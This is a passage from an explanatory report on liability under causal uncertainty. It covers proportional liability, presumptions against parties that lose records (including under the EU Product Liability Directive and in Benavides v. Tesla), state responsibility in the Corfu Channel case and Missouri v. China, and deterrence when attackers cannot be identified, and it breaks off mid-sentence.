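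Courts in France, Japan and many American states award damages for a lost chance, mostly in medical cases. A patient who lost a 30 percent chance of recovery would get 30 percent of the damages for not recovering. By 2008, 20 states and the District of Columbia had accepted this approach and 10 states had rejected it.

Awarding damages in proportion to the lost chance can be unfair to doctors if courts do it only for patients who would otherwise lose their case. Suppose careless doctors deprive ten patients of a 60 percent chance of recovery and another ten of a 40 percent chance. On average, ten of the twenty would have recovered with proper care. If the first group receives full damages under the ordinary rule and the second receives 40 percent each, the doctors will pay the equivalent of 14 full claims. Lady Hale, one of the majority in *Gregg*, described such a system as "heads you lose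 everything, tails I win something". Courts can avoid the problem by giving the first group only 60 percent, but those patients would then receive less than they do now.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Under strict liability, a person has to pay for harm even if they were not careless. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through disused shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped.

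English judges have since limited the rule to unusual uses of land and allowed a defence if a stranger deliberately caused the escape. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), the defendant did not have to pay after an unknown person blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, flooding the floor below. A company that blamed a saboteur, as Union Carbide did, might try the same defence. India's Supreme Court removed this defence for hazardous industries in *M.C. Mehta v Union of India*, which followed a gas leak in Delhi a year after the Bhopal disaster.

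Strict liability is useful when we know where the harm came from but not what went wrong there. The gas at Bhopal came from the factory, however the water got into the tank, so a strict rule without a sabotage defence would have made the company liable under all four accounts. But claimants must still connect the harm with the activity. Strict liability would not help people suing a Wuhan laboratory over COVID-19, because nobody can show that the virus came from one.

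### How the rules affect precautions

In *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability*, the economist Shavell (1983) asks which rule would lead companies to take sensible precautions. He assumes that a company cares only about money and can pay whatever it owes, and that courts can estimate the probability that it caused an injury. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it prevents, and a company will take it if it costs less than the damages the company would avoid paying. The best rule therefore makes a company's expected damages equal the harm it can expect to cause.

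Suppose 100 people living near a chemical plant fall ill each year. Each illness does $1 million of harm. The plant causes 40 of the illnesses and natural causes account for the other 60, but nobody can tell which are which. The plant could prevent 20 illnesses a year by spending $10 million on filters.

Under the ordinary rule, the plant pays nothing because there is only a 40 percent chance that it caused any given victim's harm. Filters would prevent $20 million of harm, but the plant doesn't install them because they would save it no money.

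Under proportional liability, a party pays a share of the damage equal to the probability that it caused the damage. The plant would pay 40 percent of $100 million, or $40 million. With filters there would be 80 illnesses, 20 of them due to the plant, so it would pay 25 percent of $80 million, or $20 million. The filters cost $10 million and reduce its liability by $20 million, so it would install them.

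The ordinary rule can also make companies spend too much on precautions. Suppose the plant causes 60 of the 100 illnesses. Every victim can now show a 60 percent probability that the plant caused their illness, so the plant pays for all 100, including the 40 it did not cause. If it took a different precaution that prevented 30 illnesses, it would cause only 30 of the remaining 70, or 43 percent, and would pay nothing. It would therefore be willing to spend up to $100 million to prevent $30 million of harm.

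| | Plant causes 40 of 100 illnesses | Plant causes 60 of 100 illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the precaution would prevent | $20m | $30m |
| Damages under the ordinary rule, before and after | $0, then $0 | $100m, then $0 |
| Most the plant would spend | $0 | $100m |
| Damages under proportional liability, before and after | $40m, then $20m | $60m, then $30m |
| Most the plant would spend | $20m | $30m |

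The result holds for any numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the company causes an accident, *n* the probability that nature causes one, and *L* the loss. If nobody can tell the two kinds of accident apart, the probability that the company caused a given accident is *p*/(*p* + *n*). Its expected damages under proportional liability are then:

(*p* + *n*) × *p*/(*p* + *n*) × *L* = *pL*

That equals the harm it can expect to cause. Shavell proves that this is still true when courts can identify the cause of some accidents but not others.

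These examples use strict liability. If the plant had to pay only when it was careless, it could avoid all liability by taking reasonable precautions, so it would have no reason to spend more than those precautions required. But it could still spend too little, because it would owe nothing for an illness that its carelessness probably didn't cause.

Companies can even benefit from making causes harder to trace. In one of Shavell's examples, two companies create equal risks, and for half of the accidents, nobody can tell which company was the cause. Each company is exactly 50 percent likely to have caused any of those accidents, so neither has to pay for them. Both may go into a business that does more harm than good, because each makes the other's accidents harder to trace.

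### The case against proportional liability

The most obvious objection to proportional damages is that people will pay for harm they did not cause. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a defendant caused $100 of damage. If the court awards nothing, it has a 40 percent chance of being wrong by $100, an average error of $40. If it awards $40, it has a 40 percent chance of paying the victim $60 too little and a 60 percent chance of charging the defendant $40 too much, an average error of $48. Pelled (2021), in *All-or-Nothing, or Something*, credits this point to the legal scholar David Kaye. Shavell replies that errors matter mainly for their consequences. A rule that minimises errors may let every maker of a poison go free because no single maker is more likely than not to have caused a particular death.

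The objection also has a moral version. Many legal philosophers think damages exist to right a wrong between two particular people, so the defendant owes the claimant full damages if he injured her and nothing otherwise. An award of 40 percent is therefore certain to be wrong. Pelled answers that the ordinary rule also ignores real doubt, since a defendant who is 55 percent likely to have caused the harm has to pay for all of it. But the ordinary rule at least sometimes awards the right amount, which on this view a partial award never does.

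Estimating probabilities also costs money. The parties in Heneghan's case had to estimate how much asbestos he had breathed in at each of several jobs, some of them 50 years earlier. Shavell expects a proportional rule to produce more lawsuits, because people with weak cases could still win something. He also expects more of them to go to trial, because the parties would have reason to dispute the exact probability. He recommends the rule only where uncertainty about causes is common, as with pollution and disease.

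Courts have been reluctant to go even that far, but they already do something similar when they calculate damages. If a careless driver disables a five-year-old, nobody knows what she would have earned. Courts generally use average earnings, which in effect weights every possible career by its probability. In 2019 the average American wage was $53,490 and the median was $39,810. The ordinary standard of proof would require courts to use the median, because the child would more likely than not have earned less than the average.

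### Who could have known the cause

Pelled argues that the best rule depends on who is uncertain.

If neither the parties nor the court can find out what happened, he favours proportional liability, for Shavell's reasons. Examples include the hunters and a patient who might have died even with the right diagnosis. The ordinary rule does as well only if its errors cancel out across cases. A doctor whose mistakes are 70 percent likely to have caused the harm in half of her cases, and 30 percent likely in the other half, will pay about the right total under either rule.

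Sometimes one party knows what happened but cannot or will not prove it. A driver, for instance, knows roughly how fast she was going, but the person she hit does not. Pelled finds that such people may be too careful, because extra caution helps them look innocent, or not careful enough, because they may escape liability. Proportional liability reduces the benefit of looking innocent. He therefore prefers it where good records make excessive caution the bigger danger, as in hospitals that order needless tests. Where evidence is scarce, he prefers the ordinary rule.

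In other cases both parties know the truth and only the court doesn't. Suppose a borrower repaid part of a $1,000 loan in cash while the lender counted the money. The borrower now says she owes $100, and the lender says she owes $800. If the court thinks the lender is 60 percent likely to be right, a proportional award would be the weighted average of the two claims, $520. Each party could then gain by exaggerating, since a more extreme claim pulls the average in their favour. If the court must instead choose one of the two figures, each party does better by naming a believable one. Pelled therefore recommends an all-or-nothing rule for these cases.

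After a disaster, it may be hard for a court to tell whether a company doesn't know the cause or is hiding it. A factory owner may say that an explosion destroyed all the evidence when its managers know what happened. Proportional liability would then reward the company for keeping quiet, because it would pay for, say, 40 percent of a disaster that it knows was entirely its fault. A court should be sure that the company doesn't know the cause before reducing its liability. If the company controlled the missing records, a presumption against it may be fairer.

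### When there is only one disaster

Much of the appeal of proportional liability comes from cases with many victims, such as the DES claims, where a company's overpayments and underpayments roughly cancel out. But suppose a single explosion does $1 billion of damage and there is a 40 percent chance that a company caused it. Under proportional liability, the company would pay $400 million. That is $600 million too little if it caused the explosion and $400 million too much if it didn't, and no later case will offset the error.

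Shavell's argument about precautions applies even to an accident that happens only once, because a company decides what to spend on precautions before it knows whether there will be an accident. But the company must know the liability rule in advance. A court that first adopts proportional liability after a factory explodes cannot change how that factory was run, though it may influence how other factories are run. Legislatures are better placed to choose the rule beforehand.

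The probability is also harder to estimate. Heneghan's lawyers could use studies of many other asbestos workers, but there may be no comparable group for a one-off disaster. Of the two imaginary analysts of COVID-19, Ana puts the probability of a laboratory accident at 11 percent and Ben puts it at 83 percent. For $1 billion of damage, a laboratory would owe $110 million on Ana's estimate and $830 million on Ben's. A judge with no good way to choose between them should hesitate to base a judgment on either.

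A catastrophe can also do more damage than a company can pay for. Suppose a company has $200 million and its factory could do $1 billion of damage. The chance of an explosion is 2 percent a year, and the company could halve it by spending $3 million a year. This would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year. Under strict liability, though, the company can lose only its $200 million, so the spending would cut its expected loss from $4 million a year to $2 million. Because that saves the company less than the $3 million it would spend, it won't take the precaution.

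The results are better if the company pays only when it was careless, because taking the precaution then frees it from liability and saves it the full $4 million. The saving is the same if a careless company pays only in proportion to the probability that its carelessness caused the explosion. That probability is 50 percent, since the precaution would have halved the risk, so the company would owe $500 million, which is still more than it has.

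Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014), in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability*, show that this combination also works well when judges demand too much caution, perhaps because of hindsight. A careless company that must pay for all the harm will meet even an unreasonable standard to avoid paying, but one that pays only for the harm its shortfall in care probably caused has less reason to overspend on precautions. In their model, this makes the proportional rule at least as good as strict liability, provided courts don't set the standard of care too low.

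Even under the proportional rule, a company will take the precaution only if it has enough to lose. The company in the example would skip it if it had less than $150 million, because 2 percent of $150 million is $3 million, the cost of the precaution. Under strict liability, it would need $300 million. A regulator could require factories to hold that much capital or insurance before they open.

The hardest cases are those in which perhaps nobody caused the disaster. Suppose a wildfire destroys a town, and there is a 40 percent chance that a badly maintained power line started it and a 60 percent chance that lightning did. Under proportional liability, the victims can recover at most 40 percent of their loss from the power company, because no one is liable for lightning. In the DES cases, by contrast, the manufacturers' shares add up to the whole loss. Shifting the burden of proof would make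 the company pay for everything, even though it probably did no harm. Oliphant thinks the case for liability is weakest here, because the claimant has not shown that she was wronged or that the defendant injured anyone. He thinks courts should award a proportional share at most.

The table below is a guide to which liability rule suits each kind of uncertainty. It draws on Oliphant's ranking and Pelled's distinctions. The law of a particular country may not allow the rule listed.

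| What is uncertain | Example | Most suitable rule | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger, but one failure mattered under every explanation | No public warning at Bhopal | Ordinary rule, full damages | Claimants must prove that the failure made a difference |
| Which of a few careless parties caused the harm | Two hunters | Shift the burden of proof, full damages | All of them must have been careless |
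| Which maker of an identical product injured whom | DES | Market share | Needs sales records and most of the market |
| Which victims a known polluter injured | Plant causing 40 of 100 illnesses | Proportional liability | Needs good statistics |
| What went wrong at a dangerous site | Gas leak from a factory | Strict liability, with compulsory insurance | The harm must have come from the site |
| Whether carelessness or nature caused the harm | Late cancer diagnosis, wildfire | Proportional liability at most | Victims bear the rest of the loss |
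| What happened, though one party knows | Factory owner who stays silent | Usually all or nothing, perhaps with a presumption against that party | The court must judge who really knows |
| What happened, though both parties know | Cash repayment of a loan | All or nothing | One of them may still deceive the court |

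## Making the party that controls the records bear the cost of gaps

A factory owner who holds the only record of why his plant exploded may be much better off losing it. Suppose the record would prove that his company owes $100 million, and the fine for losing it is $5 million. If the victims have no other evidence, they can't prove their case, so losing the record saves the company $95 million. If the chance of being caught and fined is only one in five, the expected saving is $99 million.

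The saving disappears if the court presumes that a company without a record is liable. The table compares a careless company, whose record would prove its fault, with a careful one, whose record would clear it.

| | Careless company pays | Careful company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the record | $100m | $0 |
| Loses it, ordinary burden of proof | $5m | $5m |
| Never makes one, ordinary burden of proof | $0 | $0 |
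| Loses it, presumption of liability | $105m | $105m |
| Never makes one, presumption of liability | $100m | $100m |

Fines for losing records are not enough, because a company can avoid them by never making records. Under the ordinary burden of proof, even the careful company has no reason to pay for a recorder, since the victims couldn't prove a case against it anyway. The presumption gives the company a reason to buy one, because the record is its defence and saves it $100 million.

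Companies have to decide what to record before they know whether an accident will happen. Suppose a plant has a 1 percent chance each year of an explosion that does $100 million of damage, and is run carefully enough that good records would clear it nine times out of ten. Under the presumption, the plant's expected liability is $1 million a year without records and $100,000 with them, so it would pay up to $900,000 a year to keep them. A plant that would be at fault for every explosion would gain nothing from keeping records.

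A presumption of liability can still be too weak to stop a company from destroying records. If a record would also prove recklessness, a court might add $200 million in punitive damages. The company would then owe $300 million if it kept the record and $105 million if it destroyed it. A manager who fears prison may also shred a record that the company would be better off keeping.

### Five legal tools

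Courts have several ways to deal with missing evidence, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

A preservation duty requires a party to keep relevant evidence. In American federal courts it begins when the party can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so after an explosion a company must stop routinely deleting emails. A company accused of breaching the duty can answer that it had no reason to expect a claim, or that it took reasonable steps and lost the data anyway.

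Sanctions punish a breach or repair the damage it did. A judge may make the party pay the other side's costs, stop it from using certain evidence or, in extreme cases, rule against it outright. The American federal rules allow sanctions for lost electronic data only if nobody can restore or replace it. If the party was careless, the judge may do no more than is necessary to undo the harm to the other side. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

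An adverse inference is a conclusion drawn against a party because it lost, destroyed or withheld evidence. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. American federal courts now allow this inference for lost electronic data only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. Intent is hard to prove, especially if the emails discussing the deletion have also been lost. The party can rebut the inference with an innocent explanation for the loss or with other evidence of what the data contained.

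Reversing the burden of proof matters most when a judge finds the evidence evenly balanced. The judge must then rule for the claimant, whereas without the reversal the defendant would win, even if the judge had drawn an adverse inference. Under Germany's civil code, if a doctor fails to record an essential step in treatment, or fails to keep the file, the court presumes that the doctor never took that step. The patient doesn't have to show that anyone meant to hide anything. The doctor can rebut the presumption by proving the step in another way, perhaps through a nurse's testimony.

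*Res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself") allows a court to treat an accident as evidence of negligence. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's upper window onto a man in the street, who didn't know how it had happened. The court held that barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, and that the dealer was responsible for this one. A defendant can answer with evidence of proper care or a plausible innocent explanation. The doctrine often permits a finding of negligence but doesn't require one, so it can be weaker than a reversed burden of proof, but it is easier for a claimant to use because no records need to be missing. It wouldn't help the victims of a wildfire that lightning could have started, because such a fire can occur without negligence.

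### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), combines several of these tools. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products and counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data.

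Suppose an AI system controls a family's boiler and the house burns down. The family doesn't know whether the software, the boiler or the wiring caused the fire.

If the family has enough evidence to make its claim plausible, such as a fire report that points to the boiler, it can ask the court to order the software's maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. According to the preamble (Council of the EU, 2024), the maker may have to create new documents by compiling the data it holds.

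The court will presume that the software was defective in any of three situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The software breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The preamble includes products that lack logging equipment required by law.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes, which is close to *res ipsa loquitur*.

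The family must still show that the defect caused the fire. The court will presume that it did if the defect is established and typically causes this kind of damage, as a faulty boiler controller probably would.

Even if the maker discloses everything, no one may be able to work out why the software raised the temperature. If technical or scientific complexity causes the family "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect or its link to the fire, the family only has to show that the defect or link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The family doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case difficult. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by proving that bad wiring started the fire.

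The directive doesn't define "likely". If it means more likely than not, the rule helps claimants a lot in Germany, where judges must normally be convinced that a fact is true. It adds little in Ireland, where claimants already need only show that their case is more likely true than not.

The disclosure rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that has deleted its logs can argue that it has nothing to disclose. The family might still rely on the rule about excessive difficulties, but that rule concerns complexity more than missing evidence. The directive leaves penalties for breaching the disclosure duty to national courts, so much will depend on how they treat destroyed records.

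### National laws and the withdrawn AI directive

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) reviewed progress in September and found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too, publishing its law on 27 October, while Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

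Finland and Sweden proposed dropping the word "excessive" from their national versions, which could make the presumption easier to obtain. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order companies to compile new documents. Finland's draft limits such orders to how existing evidence is presented and rules out fines for disobeying them. A Finnish company that ignored an order would still face the presumption that its product was defective, which may be a stronger deterrent than a fine.

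In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. The Commission also said it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal.

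In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. A leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. The AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI, and gives victims no general right to damages. The Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss on its own. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring system must therefore rely on other laws, often without help in proving what the system did.

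### Benavides v. Tesla

A crash in Key Largo, Florida, shows how much can depend on who holds the data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while bending to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

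According to ITC.ua, the car automatically sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a set of data on Autopilot's state at the time of the crash, and received confirmation of delivery. But when Angulo and the family of Benavides sued, Tesla said it didn't have the data.

The claimants' lawyers had recovered a chip from the car and hired greentheonly, a hacker known for extracting data from damaged Teslas. FlowingData (2025), quoting the Washington Post, reports that he opened a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents and within minutes found the crash data, marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Experts used the data to reconstruct what the car had detected before the crash, including pedestrians and how far away they were.

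Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. Its lawyer conceded that the company had been "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything, ITC.ua reports. The recovery of the data doesn't show whether Tesla was clumsy or hid it. Either way, if the chip had burned, the claimants might have gone to trial without the snapshot.

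In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, out of a total of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed about $243 million. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

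The jurors could see what the snapshot contained, so they didn't need an adverse inference about it. But Tesla argued after the trial that the evidence about its data was highly prejudicial and that the judge should not have admitted it. No one can know how much that evidence contributed to the punitive damages.

The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported the company. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, filed its own brief for Tesla that month, and its page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

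Under the EU directive, the maker of a defective car would owe full compensation to the victims of a similar crash, because a driver's carelessness doesn't reduce the maker's liability to other people. But the directive provides only for compensation, so the $200 million would have no equivalent.

### Objections to penalising missing records

Records also disappear for innocent reasons, such as a fire or a failed disk. Suppose half of sued companies are at fault, and that crucial records go missing in 30 percent of cases when the company is at fault and 10 percent when it isn't. A missing record then raises the probability of fault from 50 to 75 percent. If innocent losses are more common and the figures are 40 and 30 percent, the probability rises only to 57 percent.

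A presumption may still be justified when a missing record is weak evidence, because it is also meant to make companies look after their records. That is a reason to consider how easily the company could have prevented the loss. A factory that kept its only copy beside the reactor could have stored another elsewhere for very little money, but one that lost both copies in an earthquake could have done little more, and penalising it would not make anyone more careful. In either case, a judgment that rests on a presumption decides who pays without establishing that the company caused the disaster, so it doesn't justify blaming the company for causing it.

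Small companies find record-keeping harder to afford. The Bundesrat (2026), Germany's chamber of states, pointed to the cost of the new liability rules for manufacturers, especially those that make components. The directive makes one concession to small software firms by letting manufacturers that use their software agree not to recover damages from them. Victims can still sue these firms directly.

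A presumption may also have little effect on a small company, which can't lose more than it owns. If the company's product could kill many people, a regulator should require the records before the product is sold. The amount of record-keeping should depend on how dangerous the product is, since a small company's product can do as much harm as a large one's.

Privacy law can require companies to delete records that victims later need. Under the EU's data protection rules, organisations must not keep personal data longer than necessary, but the right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims. The conflict therefore arises mostly before anyone expects a claim. Suppose a chatbot company deletes conversations after 30 days, and a family learns six months later that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to a relative. A court shouldn't penalise the company for a deletion that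 the law required. But if the company were free to choose the period, it could pick 30 days because most complaints arrive later. Regulators should set a minimum period for the most important records and restrict who can read them in the meantime.

The hardest problem is that companies may keep records mainly to look good. Under a presumption, a company benefits from having a record, which gives inspectors a reason to sign checklists for inspections they never made. Engineers may also stop writing down their worries if a court could later read them. Automatic records can help expose false checklists, since a door log can show that an inspector never entered the room. Courts should also treat a forged record more harshly than a missing one, because it can send investigators after the wrong cause. To encourage engineers to write down their worries, courts could give a company credit for written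 warnings it acted on. An engineer who reports a dangerous valve would then help the company's defence, as long as someone repairs it.

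## Holding states and unidentified attackers to account

A court can presume against a company that loses its records because it can then make the company pay. It has much less power over a foreign government, which can keep investigators out, ignore a lawsuit and refuse to pay. If nobody knows who carried out an attack, there may be no one to sue. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, faced both problems in the first dispute it heard.

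### The Corfu Channel case

On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed through the Corfu Channel, close to the Albanian coast. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and a second destroyer, *Volage*, struck another while towing *Saumarez*. The explosions killed 44 people and injured 42. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 newly laid mines from the same channel.

The International Court of Justice, in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), considered three ways Albania might be responsible. Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines itself, but offered no evidence. Britain also argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's agreement. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded at a Yugoslav port a few days before the explosions. The Court replied that so grave a charge "would require a degree of certainty that has not been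 reached here", and concluded that the minelayers were unknown.

Britain's last argument succeeded. Whoever laid the mines, it said, Albania must have known about them.

The Court held that the presence of mines in Albania's waters did not by itself prove that Albania knew about them, and it left the burden of proof on Britain. But a state that controls a territory also controls access to the evidence there, so the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. The inferences drawn from that evidence still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt", a much higher standard than in most civil claims.

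Some of the evidence concerned Albania's behaviour. It had watched the channel closely since May 1946, when it fired towards two British cruisers, and its lookouts had orders to report every movement. After the British found the mines, Albania complained to the United Nations about the minesweepers but not about whoever had mined its waters, and it opened no inquiry.

The rest of the evidence concerned what the lookouts could see. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. The Court's experts sent an unlit boat past a lookout point on a moonless night, and observers on land saw and heard it.

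Albania therefore had a duty to warn ships. Even if someone had laid the mines only the night before, there was still time to warn the British squadron, because lookouts reported it almost two hours before the first explosion. Nobody signalled to it. The Court based this duty partly on "elementary considerations of humanity" and partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

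The same reasoning can apply to other disasters whose cause is unknown:

1. Identify a duty to prevent harm, give warning or cooperate that the state had whoever or whatever started the disaster.
2. Prove that the state knew of the danger in time to act.
3. Name something it could have done.
4. Estimate how much harm that would have prevented.

In the Corfu case the last step was easy, because a warning would probably have stopped the ships. Albania was responsible for all the damage, even though nobody had shown that it helped lay any of the mines.

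A state can also be accountable without being liable, because it can owe an explanation even when nobody has proved what it knew. The Court said that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory, and can't simply reply that it knows nothing about it.

The judgment was hard to enforce. In December 1949 the Court ordered Albania to pay £843,947, but Albania refused. The two countries settled only in 1992, for $2 million. The Court also can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority.

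### Duties to warn about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations require 196 countries to warn about disease. A country has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak. If the outbreak might become an international emergency, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must then keep sharing what it knows, including laboratory results, case numbers and the source of the risk. These duties apply whether the disease came from an animal or a laboratory.

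In December 2019 the WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak from the city health commission's website, not from a formal notification by China. To hold China responsible for a late warning, another country would have to prove what officials knew and when. It probably wouldn't matter that local officials hid information from Beijing, because international law generally treats their acts as acts of the state.

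The last step is much harder than in the Corfu case. An earlier warning would have given other governments more time, but many of them did little in February 2020 with the warning they had. China could be clearly at fault for a delay even if no one could say how many deaths the delay caused.

Neither the regulations nor the newer WHO Pandemic Agreement allows inspectors to enter a country without permission. Under the regulations, the WHO can ask a country to confirm reports of an outbreak, and the country must send a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO can also offer to help investigate. If the country refuses, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments. Amendments that took effect in September 2025, which the United States rejected, created a higher level of alert called a pandemic emergency but no power to inspect.

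The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it is not yet in force. Countries can sign it only after the members adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines and drugs developed from them, and it takes effect after 60 countries ratify it. It commits countries to better disease surveillance and laboratory safety. It also states that the WHO gains no authority to order changes in a country's laws or policies.

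Governments negotiated both texts, and few of them want foreign inspectors in their own laboratories. In July 2021 China rejected a WHO plan for a second study of the pandemic's origin that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. A treaty without inspections can still be useful after such a refusal, because other countries can criticise the refusal as a failure to cooperate.

### Missouri v. China

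In April 2020 the American state of Missouri sued China, its Communist Party, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and six other Chinese bodies. It made four claims:

- The defendants had created a public nuisance.
- They had carried on an abnormally dangerous activity.
- They had allowed the virus to spread.
- They had hoarded masks and other protective equipment.

American law makes foreign states immune from most lawsuits. One exception covers commercial activity, the kind of thing a private business might do. A district judge dismissed the whole case in 2022, but in January 2024 a divided appeals court revived the hoarding claim because private companies can also buy up scarce goods. The other three claims remained barred, so the court never had to decide whether the virus came from a laboratory.

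China refused to take part. When a foreign state does not take part, American law allows a judgment against it only if the claimant presents "evidence satisfactory to the court". The US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, in its *Memorandum and Judgment* (2025), treated Missouri's evidence as uncontested. It found that, wherever the virus came from, China knew about it long before the rest of the world.

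According to the judgment, China took control of factories that made protective equipment, including American-owned ones, while publicly denying that the virus spread between people. It also bought heavily abroad, and its imports of protective masks from the United States rose by more than 1,600 percent in January and February 2020.

The judge ordered the defendants to pay $24,488,825,457. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit* explains the calculation. Missouri's expert estimated that the hoarding would cost the state $8.04 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051, and the state had spent an extra $123 million on protective equipment. The judge added the two figures and tripled the total, as competition law permits.

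Missouri had avoided the dispute over the virus's origin, but it still needed to show how much of its loss came from hoarding. The Transnational Litigation Blog calls the damages "fanciful" and points out that the judgment contains no discussion of causation. Missouri was among the last states to order people to stay at home, which may also have affected its losses. The blog also objects that the judge treated nine defendants as one, although a government that bought up masks and a research institute that studied viruses did and knew different things.

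The findings about what China knew are also weaker than they look. The judge thought China probably knew of the virus by September 2019, relying partly on a statement that a professor made and later tried to retract, and on inconclusive reports of sick researchers at the Wuhan institute. The judge in Missouri and the judges in the Corfu case relaxed the rules of evidence because a state controlled the proof, but Albania had lawyers in court to challenge Britain's case, while China had none at the Missouri trial.

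There is no report that Missouri has collected any money. American law generally protects a foreign state's property from seizure unless the state used it for the activity behind the claim, here the hoarding of protective equipment. That exception would not cover Chinese-owned farmland in Missouri. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) reports that Missouri asked the US State Department in November 2025 to deliver the judgment to six of the nine defendants. Missouri left out the Wuhan institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, perhaps because it had notified them of the lawsuit only by email. Their property has less protection than that of the other defendants. The same month, a judge in Mississippi awarded that state more than $25 billion on a similar claim.

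The Epoch Times (2026), a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, reports that Hubei province, one of the defendants, hired an American law firm in August 2026 to overturn the judgment, and that Missouri says the challenge comes too late. Three other defendants, the Wuhan city government, the institute and the academy, have sued Missouri for defamation in a Wuhan court. The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026) reports that the court took up the case in November. The claimants want an apology and a reported 356 billion yuan, or about $53 billion. Legal experts told the Salina Post (2025) that the countersuit could expose American assets abroad to retaliation.

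Other countries besides China have kept medical supplies for their own people. Critics accused the United States of hoarding vaccines in 2021, and Americans would probably object if a Chinese court fined their country billions of dollars for it. Lawsuits like Missouri's may satisfy voters, but they are a poor way to obtain compensation or find out what happened.

### Deterring an attacker nobody can identify

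Governments sometimes retaliate instead of suing, especially after cyberattacks. They hope the threat of retaliation will deter future attacks, but they may not know whom to retaliate against. In 1998 someone broke into American military computers through a network in Abu Dhabi. The United States suspected Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

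In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model this problem mathematically, using one defender and several possible attackers.

1. One of the attackers gets an opportunity. It attacks if its gain is greater than the extra retaliation it expects to suffer as a result.
2. The defender sees a noisy signal, meaning evidence that may be misleading. It may miss a real attack, see an attack where there was none or suspect the wrong country.
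3. The defender works out how likely each suspect is to be guilty, from the signal and from how often each one attacks.
4. The defender decides whether to retaliate against each suspect.

Suppose that retaliating against the guilty country is worth *y* to the defender, and retaliating against an innocent one is worth *y* − 1, which is a loss. If the probability of guilt is *b*, the expected value of retaliating is:

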